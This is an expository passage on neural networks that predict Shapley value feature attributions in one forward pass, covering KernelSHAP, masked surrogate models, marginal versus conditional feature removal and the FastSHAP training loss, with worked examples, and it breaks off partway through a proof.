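# Neural networks that predict Shapley values in one forward pass

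## Shapley values and the idea of predicting them with a network

A Shapley value explanation divides one prediction of a machine learning model among the features of the input, giving each feature a number for its share. The features may be the columns of a table, the patches of an image or the words of a text. Lloyd Shapley proposed the division rule in 1953, in cooperative game theory, for sharing a joint profit among players. The drawback is that a good estimate for a single input can take thousands of runs of the model.

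An amortized explainer avoids most of that computation at the time of use. It is a second neural network that is trained once and then outputs all the shares for a new input in one forward pass (a single run from input to output). *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) introduced the approach for Shapley values. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for models that answer questions about images, which runs 187 times faster than the standard sampling method.

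### From a model to a game

Feature attribution methods give every input feature a score for its influence. A global attribution describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, while a local one describes a single prediction, such as one patient's diagnosis. Shapley explainers produce local attributions. For a linear model $f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d$, the obvious answer is that feature $i$ contributes $\beta_i x_i$. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that even this answer depends on a choice of baseline, because it compares the feature's actual value with zero, which may have no particular meaning.

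A deep network has no such coefficients, so many methods remove features and record how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) covers 26 of these methods. Removing features one at a time is not enough, because if either of two features suffices for the prediction, removing only one leaves the output unchanged and neither gets credit.

Shapley's rule uses every combination of features instead. A coalition is a subset $S$ of the $d$ features that stays in the input while the rest drop out. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's output for that input with only the features in $S$ available. Chen and colleagues compare this to a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up.

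A network with twelve inputs needs twelve numbers, so to treat it as a game of this kind, somebody has to decide what replaces the missing features. The replacement could be a fixed baseline value, values drawn from other rows of the data, or values that are plausible given the features still present. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) lists these as three different games on the same model, and their Shapley values can differ.

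Suppose an invented model estimates the probability that a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, from education (feature 1), weekly hours (feature 2) and month of birth (feature 3). For one person, the value function is:

| Coalition $S$ | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v(S)$ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The three features together lift the output from 0.2 to 0.9, so there is 0.7 to share out. Feature 1 adds 0.3 on its own but 0.6 once feature 2 is present, and neither figure has a better claim to be "its" contribution. The Shapley value averages over all such cases. Writing $D$ for the set of all features, it is

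$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in $v$ from adding feature $i$ to the coalition $S$. The fraction is the share of all $d!$ orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three features it equals 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one and 1/3 for the coalition of two, which gives

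$$\phi_1=\tfrac13(0.5-0.2)+\tfrac16(0.9-0.3)+\tfrac16(0.5-0.2)+\tfrac13(0.9-0.3)=0.45,$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac13(0.3-0.2)+\tfrac16(0.9-0.5)+\tfrac16(0.3-0.2)+\tfrac13(0.9-0.5)=0.25.$$

Adding feature 3 never changes $v$, so $\phi_3=0$. The values sum to $v(\text{all})-v(\text{none})=0.7$, a property that game theorists call efficiency. The game adds a bonus of 0.3 only when features 1 and 2 are both present, and the formula splits it evenly between them.

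Shapley proved that no other rule has efficiency and three other properties, which Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) state as axioms in *Shapley Values*. Under symmetry, features with equal effects on every coalition get equal shares. Under the dummy axiom, a feature with no effect gets nothing. Under linearity, a feature's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each game. All four properties concern the game, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading them as statements about the model. With some ways of removing features, a feature that the model's formula never uses can still receive credit because it carries information about one that the formula does use.

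The formula for one feature compares each of the $2^{d-1}$ coalitions without it to the same coalition with that feature added. These pairs include all $2^d$ coalitions, which is eight in the example. A census table that Jethani and colleagues used has 12 features and so 4,096 coalitions, which is still manageable, but their table of company bankruptcies has 96 features, and $2^{96}$ is about $8\times10^{28}$. Chen and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast algorithm for it. Linear models and decision trees have enough structure for exact shortcuts under some ways of removing features. For most other models, including neural networks, people estimate Shapley values from a sample of coalitions.

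### Sampling, one input at a time

Permutation sampling draws a random order of the features, starts from $v(\text{none})$, adds the features one by one and records the change in $v$ that each causes. It repeats this with fresh orders and averages each feature's changes. In the example game, the order 1, 2, 3 gives changes of 0.3, 0.4 and 0 for features 1, 2 and 3, and the reverse order gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0. The averages, 0.45, 0.25 and 0, are already the exact Shapley values. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that an order and its reverse always suffice when features interact at most in pairs, as they do here. A single pair of orders can fail when more than two features interact. In a five-feature game of theirs, one pair gave a feature 1.48 where the exact value was 0.60. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exact at any sample size, and it converges to the exact values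 as more orders are averaged. Each order takes about $d$ evaluations of $v$, because the value computed after adding one feature is reused when adding the next. The changes along any order add up to $v(\text{all})-v(\text{none})$, so the estimates satisfy efficiency even after a single order.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, gets to the same values by regression. It approximates the game by an additive one, in which a coalition is worth $v(\text{none})$ plus a fixed number $\phi_i$ for each member. The Shapley values are the numbers that fit best under a particular weighting of the coalitions:

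$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<d}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i=v(D)-v(\varnothing),$$

$$\mu(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

The denominator of $\mu$ is zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite. An infinite weight forces a perfect fit, so two constraints replace these coalitions' terms in the sum. The intercept must equal $v(\varnothing)$, and the values must satisfy efficiency. With three features, the six remaining coalitions each have a weight of 1/3. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014, seventy times less. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues give the intuition that a single feature's effect shows most clearly in very small and very large coalitions.

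The best fit usually has some error. In the example game, the exact Shapley values miss $v$ by 0.15 on four of the six coalitions because an additive game cannot express the joint bonus of features 1 and 2. No other three numbers that sum to 0.7 fit better. A training loss built on the same regression therefore stays above zero even for a perfect explainer.

Solving the full problem would again need $v$ for every coalition. KernelSHAP draws $n$ coalitions with probability proportional to $\mu$, evaluates $v$ on each and solves the small regression exactly. If $z$ is the vector with a one for each feature in the coalition and a zero for each feature outside it, $\hat A$ the average of $zz^\top$ over the sample and $\hat b$ the average of $z\,(v(z)-v(\mathbf 0))$, then the estimate is

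$$\hat\phi=\hat A^{-1}\Bigl(\hat b-\mathbf 1\,\frac{\mathbf 1^\top\hat A^{-1}\hat b-v(\mathbf 1)+v(\mathbf 0)}{\mathbf 1^\top\hat A^{-1}\mathbf 1}\Bigr).$$

The second term inside the brackets is the correction that makes the values sum to the right total.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, showed that this estimate converges to the Shapley values and that its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes four times as many evaluations of $v$. In 250 repeated runs on a census prediction, they found that nearly all of the error was random scatter rather than bias. The estimator is not strictly unbiased, and Mayer and Wüthrich observe that a sample can by chance contain too few distinct coalitions to determine a solution.

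Covert and Lee improved KernelSHAP with little extra computation by pairing every sampled coalition with its complement. Pairing works very well in practice, but for years nobody could fully explain why. Fumagalli and colleagues later proved that KernelSHAP with pairing gives exactly the same estimates as a regression that also has a term for every pair of features.

Samplers have also improved in other ways. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit decision trees to the sampled values of $v$, compute the trees' own Shapley values efficiently and use the samples again to correct for the trees' errors. For the same number of evaluations, this estimator's error can be 11 times lower than that of permutation sampling and 6.5 times lower than that of KernelSHAP, though it does worse than KernelSHAP when the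 budget is small. Most comparisons in the literature on amortized explainers use KernelSHAP or permutation sampling as the baseline, and outperforming either is somewhat less impressive than it was in 2021.

### One network for all inputs

Each of these samplers starts from scratch on every new input, so earlier explanations do not reduce the work for the next one. In a vision-language model, one image can become more than a thousand tokens (the small units that the model processes), and each evaluation of $v$ is a full run of a large network. Thousands of evaluations per explanation are therefore infeasible for routine use. Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, mention two commercial settings where speed matters most: continuous monitoring of a model, and services that must supply attributions to many users.

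Amortization means spending compute once on training so that each later explanation needs little. This is possible because, for a given model and a given way of removing features, the Shapley values are a function that maps the input $x$ to $d$ numbers. A neural network can learn this function from examples if the function is reasonably regular. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) note in *Stochastic Amortization* that similar data points often have similar outputs, which they give as one reason for optimism.

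The Shapley value formula supports this. Its weights sum to one, so if the value functions of two inputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every coalition, their Shapley values differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. If the model has no sharp jumps, two people with nearly the same record must therefore have nearly the same explanation. Where a small change in the input flips the model's output, the explanations can jump too, which makes them harder for the network to learn. Covert and colleagues also point to pretrained networks, which already extract useful features and can be adapted to the new task with modest additional training.

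Users can reduce the error in a sampled estimate by running the sampler for longer. They lose this control with a trained explainer, which gives the same answer each time it is run on the same input. Chen and colleagues caution that the explainer's accuracy is imperfect and varies from one training run to the next.

Training an explainer on exact Shapley values would require computing them for many inputs, which is the computation the explainer is meant to avoid. Researchers have found two ways around this. Jethani and colleagues substitute the explainer's output for $\phi$ in the least squares problem above and minimize the squared error averaged over inputs and sampled coalitions. The exact Shapley values solve that problem for each input separately, so a flexible enough explainer that minimizes the average must output them, even though training uses no Shapley values.

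Covert and colleagues instead use regression onto estimates. They run a low-compute sampler on each training input and train the explainer to predict its estimates, relying on the sampling errors to cancel out across the training set. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues chose regression because the coalition loss requires new evaluations of $v$ at every training step, which takes too much compute with their large models. They evaluate a fixed set of coalitions once per input, store the results and compute KernelSHAP estimates from them as targets.

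Both routes need $v(S)$ for many coalitions, which usually requires a third model in addition to the trained model $f$ being explained and the explainer, the network that outputs the attributions. Most models cannot handle inputs with missing features, so Jethani and colleagues by default train a surrogate, a model that takes masked inputs and learns to match the output of $f$ when features are missing. Each run of the surrogate gives one value of $v(S)$. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues don't need a surrogate because they can hide tokens from a vision-language model by switching off attention to them. When a surrogate is used, the explainer learns from it rather than from $f$, so even a perfect explainer returns the Shapley values of the surrogate's game.

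## Masked surrogate models that stand in for removed features

A neural network's first layer multiplies every input by weights, so the network cannot run when some inputs are missing. In their survey of removal methods, Covert and colleagues therefore distinguish the explained model $f$ from a second function $F(x,S)$, which returns a prediction for any coalition $S$ of features. For a fixed input $x$, $F(x,S)$ is the value function $v(S)$. They require that $F$ not depend on the values of features outside $S$, and that it equal $f(x)$ when every feature is present. Blurring part of a photograph breaks the first requirement, because large shapes such as mountains stay visible through the blur.

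### Three ways to remove a feature

Write $x_S$ for the values of the features in the coalition and $\bar S$ for the features outside it. The most common choices of value function are

$$v_{\text{baseline}}(S)=f(x_S,b_{\bar S}),\qquad v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Baseline removal replaces the missing features with fixed values $b$, such as column means for a table or gray pixels for an image, and needs one run of $f$ per coalition. Marginal removal averages the output of $f$ over replacement values from many rows of the data, whether or not those values are plausible alongside $x_S$. Conditional removal averages only over values that occur together with $x_S$.

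If the features are statistically independent, marginal and conditional removal give the same result. If the model is also linear, so does replacing each removed feature with its mean. Covert and colleagues note that both assumptions rarely hold for the complex models that people want to explain.

A small example shows how far the answers can differ. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two records of the same fair coin flip, so they are always both 0 or both 1, and the model is $f(x)=x_1$. For the input $(1,1)$, the three games are:

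| Removal | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, $b=(0,0)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Marginal and conditional removal differ only in $v(\{2\})$. Marginal removal keeps $x_2=1$ and draws $x_1$ from its marginal distribution, so half of its inputs are $(0,1)$, a combination that never occurs in the data. Conditional removal averages over inputs with $x_2=1$, where $x_1$ is always 1.

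In the conditional game, features 1 and 2 each add 0.5 if they come first and nothing if they come second, which averages to 0.25. So feature 2 gets half the credit even though the model never uses it. This does not violate the dummy axiom, because feature 2 changes $v$ in this game.

### Which attributions are right

A second model, $g(x)=x_2$, gives the same output as $f$ on every input that can occur. Conditional removal gives both models the attributions 0.25 and 0.25, while marginal removal gives 0.5 and 0 for $f$ but 0 and 0.5 for $g$. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, consider this a drawback of marginal removal, because a developer can hide what a model depends on by swapping it for one that behaves identically on the data but has a different explanation.

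They demonstrated this with a neural network that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. They trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when the entry for sex was switched. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people and was equally accurate. The marginal Shapley value for sex, averaged over the dataset, dropped to zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks, because other columns still carried information about sex.

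The unrealistic inputs that marginal removal creates can also make explanations wrong. Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 points with 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden binary variable. In the 1% of points that are outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector classified every point correctly, and a correct explanation of an outlier should rank those five features highest. Under marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations failed to do so even with minimal noise, and two thirds failed at the highest noise level, because splicing rows with different hidden values creates new outliers. Conditional removal had a much lower error rate, but it had an advantage in this test because the experimenters knew the data distribution exactly.

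Covert and colleagues also argue from probability. Many models estimate the probability of an outcome given all the features, so it is natural to read $F(x,S)$ as the probability given only the features in $S$. Once $f$ and the data distribution are fixed, the conditional expectation is the only such function consistent with the rules of probability.

People who favor marginal removal want to know instead what the model's formula does with its inputs. In the coin example, changing $x_2$ while holding $x_1$ fixed never changes the output, so a person who took $\phi_2=0.25$ to mean that $x_2$ influences the prediction would be wrong. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, prefer conditional removal but draw a similar distinction, saying that marginal and baseline removal emphasize the algebraic structure of the model over the statistical structure of the data. They add that these two methods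 have been easier to use because they run the explained model almost unchanged.

The census experiment can also be read as evidence for marginal removal. The penalty trained the network to ignore the sex column, and the marginal value of zero correctly reflects that, while the conditional values barely change. This difference could matter after deployment. If the two coin records stopped matching, $f$ and $g$ would start to give different outputs, and only marginal removal would have distinguished them beforehand.

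The choice therefore depends on what the user wants to know. Someone auditing a lender for discrimination needs conditional values to see whether information about sex reaches the decision, directly or through other features. Marginal values are better for debugging how the model uses a particular column, though for a complex network they depend partly on erratic behavior far from the training data. Neither is the agreed default. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, call the conditional version standard, but the widely used SHAP software applied marginal removal by default when Covert and colleagues surveyed the field.

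Amortization does not require a particular kind of feature removal, since Jethani and colleagues trained accurate explainers with all three. They made conditional removal the default partly because a surrogate can evaluate it with little computation.

### Training one network for every coalition

Conditional removal requires a different conditional distribution for each coalition, and these distributions are unknown. In a table with a few yes-or-no columns, one can average over the rows that match $x_S$, but with continuous features or many columns, usually no rows match.

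One remedy is to train a separate regression model for each coalition to predict the output of $f$ from that coalition's features alone. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional Shapley values, notes that this becomes infeasible as the number of features grows. The separate models also cannot share what they learn, even when their coalitions are nearly the same. Another option is a generative network that produces plausible values for the missing features, but every evaluation of $v$ then requires many samples and a run of $f$ on each.

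A supervised surrogate replaces all of this with one network $g$ that accepts any coalition. One step of its training goes as follows:

1. Draw an input $x$ from the training data and run the explained model on it. For a classifier with $K$ classes, the result is a list of probabilities $f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x)$. The true label plays no part.
2. Draw a mask at random, which fixes the coalition $S$ of features to keep.
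3. Replace every feature outside $S$ with a mask value that never occurs in the data. Frye and colleagues used $-1$. If the mask value were an ordinary 0, the surrogate could not distinguish a missing feature from one that is really 0. Another solution, which Olsen and Christensen describe, is to fill in zeros and add one extra input per feature to mark whether it is missing.
4. Run the surrogate on the masked input and adjust its weights to bring its output closer to $f(x)$. The explained model stays fixed.

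The measure of closeness in the last step is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and positive otherwise:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_S)\bigr)=\sum_{y=1}^{K}f_y(x)\log\frac{f_y(x)}{g_y(x_S)}.$$

Jethani and colleagues trained their surrogates with this loss, and *FW-Shapley* (2025) still uses it for a newer explainer. Frye and colleagues minimized the squared difference instead, which also works for models that predict a number.

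The distribution of the masks matters because the surrogate needs training on very small and very large coalitions, which have the greatest weight in the KernelSHAP regression. If each of 196 image patches were kept independently with probability one half, the number kept would nearly always be within 20 of 98, and the surrogate would see almost no coalitions of those sizes. Jethani and colleagues draw masks with probability proportional to the KernelSHAP weights. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, first draw the number of features to keep, with every number equally likely, and then choose that many at random.

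### Why the optimum is the conditional expectation

Many inputs can look the same once some of their features are hidden. The surrogate must produce the same output for all of them, which will be the one that best fits their targets overall.

To find it, fix a coalition $S$ and the visible values $x_S$, and let $q$ be the surrogate's output. Write $\bar f=\mathbb E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$ for the average output of the explained model over all inputs with these visible values. The expected loss is

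$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_y f_y(X)\log f_y(X)\,\Big|\,x_S\Bigr]-\sum_y\bar f_y\log q_y .$$

The first term does not contain $q$, so no choice of output affects it. In the second term, the expectation has passed through to $f_y$ because $\log q_y$ is the same for all these inputs. Adding and subtracting $\sum_y\bar f_y\log\bar f_y$ turns the whole expression into

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,q)+\text{a constant}.$$

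The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $q=\bar f$. The optimal surrogate therefore outputs the conditional expectation, even though training never estimates a conditional distribution. Squared error has the same optimum because $\mathbb E[(f-q)^2\mid x_S]$ equals the variance of $f$ given $x_S$ plus $(\bar f-q)^2$.

In the coin example, let $x_1$ be the predicted probability of a "yes". When the mask leaves only $x_2=1$ visible, every matching training input has the target 1, so the surrogate learns $v(\{2\})=1$. When the mask hides both features, half of the targets are 1 and half are 0. An output of 0.5 gives an average loss of 0.69, compared with 0.92 for an output of 0.8, so the surrogate learns to output 0.5. The remaining loss of 0.69 is unavoidable because a fully masked input contains no information about the flip.

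The proof requires that every coalition have a positive chance of being drawn and that the mask be independent of the input. If inputs of one class tended to get particular masks, the pattern of missing features would reveal the class. Covert and colleagues note in their survey that this can happen in L2X, an earlier explanation method whose masks depend on the input.

A trained surrogate needs one call per coalition, whereas marginal removal with 100 background rows needs 100 calls to the explained model. In the experiments of Frye and colleagues, the surrogate needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as their generative network to estimate Shapley values with the same statistical error. However, the generative network depends only on the data, so it can serve any number of models, while a surrogate has to be retrained for each explained model.

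### Hiding patches from a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, typically 14 rows of 14, and turns each of the 196 patches into a token. Its layers pass information between tokens through attention. For each token, a layer computes a score for every token, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one using a function called softmax, and updates the token with the weighted average of all the tokens' content.

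Unlike most networks, a transformer can process any number of tokens, so a missing patch needs no replacement. Covert and colleagues therefore hide patches with attention masking. They set the score of every hidden token to a very large negative number before the softmax, which gives that token a weight of zero. If three tokens have equal scores, their weights are 1/3 each, and hiding the third changes the weights to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Zeroing the third weight after the softmax would leave 1/3, 1/3 and 0, which do not sum to one.

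Applying the mask in every layer keeps information in hidden patches from reaching visible ones indirectly. The prediction comes from an additional class token and is the same as if the network had received only the visible patches. Some transformers average the tokens at the end instead, and they must also leave the hidden ones out of that average.

This removes all the information in a patch, but it does not ensure a sensible prediction, because a classifier trained on whole images has not been trained to predict from 30 scattered patches. Covert and colleagues therefore create a surrogate by fine-tuning a copy of the classifier on randomly masked images with the KL loss above. In their experiments, fine-tuning took 50 passes through the training data, twice as many as training the original classifier. No surrogate is needed if the classifier was trained with random masks from the start.

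To find out whether the fine-tuning was necessary, they compared seven ways of removing patches on three datasets: everyday photographs (ImageNette), X-rays of bones and joints (MURA) and pictures of pets. Five of the methods used the original classifier:

- attention masking before the softmax
- attention masking after the softmax
- setting the pixels of a patch to zero
- setting its token to zero
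- pasting in random patches from other images

The remaining two used fine-tuned classifiers, one with attention masking and one with zeroed pixels. The researchers removed more and more patches at random and measured the KL divergence between each resulting prediction and the full-image prediction.

Most methods did well with fewer than 25% of the patches removed, especially on ImageNette, where the objects are large. When more patches were removed, the original classifiers' predictions began to diverge. The two fine-tuned versions were about equally good and had the lowest divergence at every level of removal. So fine-tuning mattered more than how the patches were hidden, and attention masking without fine-tuning was not enough.

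The 25% threshold matters for Shapley estimates because, under the KernelSHAP weights with 196 patches, about 60% of sampled coalitions are missing at least a quarter of the patches. On those coalitions, an original classifier's outputs partly reflect how unusual the inputs are.

The comparison somewhat favors the fine-tuned models, since they were trained to minimize the divergence used to evaluate them. However, classification accuracy, which they were not directly trained to maximize, showed a similar pattern. The results are also a reason for caution about the vision-language explainer of Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues, which relies on attention masking without a surrogate. Larger models may tolerate missing tokens better than these classifiers did, but this would have to be tested separately.

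### How surrogate error reaches the attributions

A real surrogate $\hat v$ differs from the ideal value function $v$ by some error $e(S)=\hat v(S)-v(S)$ on each coalition. Because Shapley values are linear in the game,

$$\phi_i(\hat v)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(e).$$

The error in the attributions is thus the Shapley value of the surrogate's error. Suppose the surrogate in the coin example outputs 0.9 for $v(\{2\})$, where the exact value is 1. The attributions change from 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.30 and 0.20. They still sum to 0.5, so checking the efficiency property would not reveal the error.

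The $2\varepsilon$ bound for similar inputs applies here too, where $\varepsilon$ is the surrogate's largest error on any coalition. Errors that vary randomly will partly cancel in the average over coalitions, but systematic errors will not. For example, if the surrogate's output is 0.05 too high whenever a certain feature is present, that feature's attribution is also 0.05 too high.

More computation at the explanation stage does not reduce the error that comes from the surrogate. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (2025) combines KernelSHAP with a neural surrogate to divide responsibility for carbon emissions. Its error bound has a sampling term, which shrinks to zero as the number of coalitions grows, and a surrogate term, which remains. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a surrogate made of decision trees, whose Shapley values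 can be computed exactly, so all the remaining error comes from the surrogate. An amortized explainer has this error too, plus its own prediction error.

The ideal value function satisfies $v(\text{all})=f(x)$, but a surrogate is a separate network and is not guaranteed to match $f$ even when no feature is missing. If its output on the complete input is off by $\delta$, that error shifts each of the $d$ attributions by $\delta/d$. The shift is only $\delta/196$ for an image with 196 patches, but $\delta/4$ for a table with four columns. The attributions sum to the surrogate's $v(\text{all})-v(\text{none})$, so a user who adds them to $v(\text{none})$ to recover the actual prediction will be off by $\delta$.

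The choice of masks can make this worse. As Jethani and colleagues define it, the KernelSHAP distribution never draws the full or the empty coalition. A surrogate trained only on such masks has to extrapolate to these two coalitions, whose values fix the sum of the attributions. The scheme for vision transformers draws each of them about once in 197 masks. Users can check the gap at the full coalition by running the surrogate and the original network on unmasked test inputs.

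The check is harder for the other coalitions because the exact conditional expectation is usually unknown. Frye and colleagues measured the mean squared difference between $f(x)$ and the estimated $v(S)$ on test data, with coalitions drawn according to the Shapley weights. They trained the surrogate and the generative network ten times each, and the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over those runs.

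| Dataset | Marginal removal | Generative network | Surrogate | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 ± 0.0007 | 0.0441 ± 0.0002 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 ± 0.0009 | 0.0200 ± 0.0001 | unknown |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 ± 0.0006 | 0.0250 ± 0.0001 | unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 ± 0.0005 | 0.0121 ± 0.0001 | unknown |

The surrogate had the lowest error on all four datasets and varied least between runs. Marginal removal was bound to do badly here because it is not designed to estimate the conditional expectation.

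No model can score zero, because the visible features do not fully determine $f(x)$. The drug-use data have only ten yes-or-no features, so the experimenters could compute the lowest possible score from matching rows. The surrogate's score was 0.0005 higher. By the decomposition of squared error above, this difference is the average squared error in $v(S)$, so the surrogate's typical error was about 0.02 on a probability scale. The same calculation gives 0.10 for the generative network. The size of the surrogate's error on the other three datasets is unknown.

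These results are encouraging for small problems, but the stability test covers only the average loss. Two training runs can reach the same average loss but make errors on different coalitions, which would give an individual input different attributions.

Olsen and Christensen measured the effect on the attributions directly. They simulated data with eight correlated features from a known distribution so they could compute the true conditional Shapley values. They then compared many estimators on 250 test points. The regression methods included both single surrogates and separate models for each coalition. TabPFN, a pretrained network for tables, had made the separate models more practical because it makes predictions from a set of example rows without retraining.

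Separate models for each coalition were generally more accurate than the surrogates, as in an earlier comparison where they quite consistently ranked first. One likely reason is that a single surrogate has few examples of each coalition. With eight features, there are 254 coalitions besides the full and empty ones, so the limit of 50,000 example rows left fewer than 200 for each. Even so, with TabPFN as the surrogate, the single-model approach outperformed the generative methods when the features were strongly correlated. Using one network for all coalitions therefore loses some accuracy, and for images or wide tables there is no practical way to avoid this loss.

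Surrogate error is also easy to overlook in published results. When Jethani and colleagues test an explainer trained on a surrogate, they compute the reference values by running KernelSHAP to convergence on that same surrogate. An explainer could match those values perfectly and still be as wrong about $f$ as the surrogate is.

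## The FastSHAP training loss

Jethani and colleagues' FastSHAP trains the explainer by putting its output into the KernelSHAP regression, with the surrogate supplying $v(S)$. *LightningSHAP* (Napolitano and Cagliero, 2026) still describes FastSHAP as the state of the art among neural estimators.

### From many regressions to one loss

A classifier gives each input $x$ a separate game for each class $y$. Write $v_{x,y}(S)$ for the surrogate's probability of class $y$ when only the features in $S$ are visible. A single network with weights $\theta$ outputs the attributions $\phi_i(x,y;\theta)$ for every pair, and training minimizes

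$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_x\,\mathbb E_y\,\mathbb E_S\Bigl[\Bigl(v_{x,y}(S)-v_{x,y}(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)=v_{x,y}(D)-v_{x,y}(\varnothing)\quad\text{for all }x,y.$$

The inputs $x$ are drawn from the training data, the classes uniformly at random, and the coalitions $S$ with probability proportional to their KernelSHAP weight $\mu(S)$. The true label of $x$ is not used. Because the classes are drawn uniformly, the explainer also learns to explain classes to which the model assigns low probability.

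The explainer receives the complete input, never the coalition. Its one set of attributions has to fit all coalitions as well as possible.

### Why the exact Shapley values are the optimum

A flexible enough explainer minimizes this loss by solving the KernelSHAP regression for every pair $(x,y)$. The solution of this regression is the Shapley values. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2023) proves this with Lagrange multipliers, but a shorter proof compares two features at a time.

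At the best fit, moving a tiny amount of credit from feature $j$ to feature $i$ cannot lower the loss. Such a move keeps the total the same and only affects coalitions that contain exactly one of the two features. Setting the derivative of the loss along this move to zero gives

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{T\subseteq D\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})\bigr].$$

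The fractions are the KernelSHAP weights of coalitions with $|T|+1$ members, rescaled to sum to one. Subtracting the Shapley formula for $j$ from the formula for $i$ gives the same expression, so the regression and the Shapley formula give the same difference between any two features' values. Both also satisfy efficiency, so their totals are the same. The two methods therefore give the same $d$ values.

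In the three-feature income example, the formula gives $\phi_1-\phi_2=\tfrac12(0.5-0.3)+\tfrac12(0.5-0.3)=0.2$, which matches the exact values of 0.45 and 0.25.

Without the efficiency constraint, the proof's formula for the differences between attributions still holds, but their total can change. In the example, the best unconstrained fit is $(0.39,\,0.19,\,-0.06)$, which sums to 0.52 instead of 0.70 because every attribution is 0.06 too low. Its average squared error over the six coalitions is 0.006, compared with 0.015 for the exact Shapley values, so an unconstrained explainer would learn the wrong values, although it would still rank the features correctly.

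Jethani and colleagues state the other conditions for reaching the optimum:

- The training data must be large enough to represent the distribution of inputs.
- The network must be expressive enough to represent the function from inputs to Shapley values. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function, and this one is continuous if the surrogate is a continuous neural network, because Shapley values are weighted sums of the surrogate's outputs.
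- The optimization must actually find the global minimum.

No real training run meets these conditions exactly. The guarantee also covers only inputs from the training distribution. Covert and colleagues later bounded an imperfect explainer's average error in terms of its excess loss.

### Spreading the efficiency gap evenly

A neural network's raw outputs will not add up to the required total by themselves. Jethani and colleagues correct them with a step called additive efficient normalization. If $\hat\phi$ is the raw output for one input and class, the corrected attributions are

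$$\phi_i^{\text{eff}}=\hat\phi_i+\frac{g}{d},\qquad g=v(D)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{j=1}^{d}\hat\phi_j.$$

The number $g$ is the efficiency gap, and each feature gets an equal share of it. (The formula in the appendix of the *FastSHAP* paper has a minus sign before the correction, which would double the gap.)

Suppose an explainer outputs $(0.30,\,0.20,\,0.05)$ for the person in the income example. These numbers sum to 0.55, which is 0.15 short of the correct total of 0.70, so every feature gets another 0.05, giving $(0.35,\,0.25,\,0.10)$. The exact values are $(0.45,\,0.25,\,0)$, so the squared error falls from $0.15^2+0.05^2+0.05^2=0.0275$ to $0.10^2+0^2+0.10^2=0.020$.

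Normalization can never increase the squared error. Let $\phi^*$ be the exact Shapley values and $\mathbf 1$ the vector of ones. The error of the raw output is

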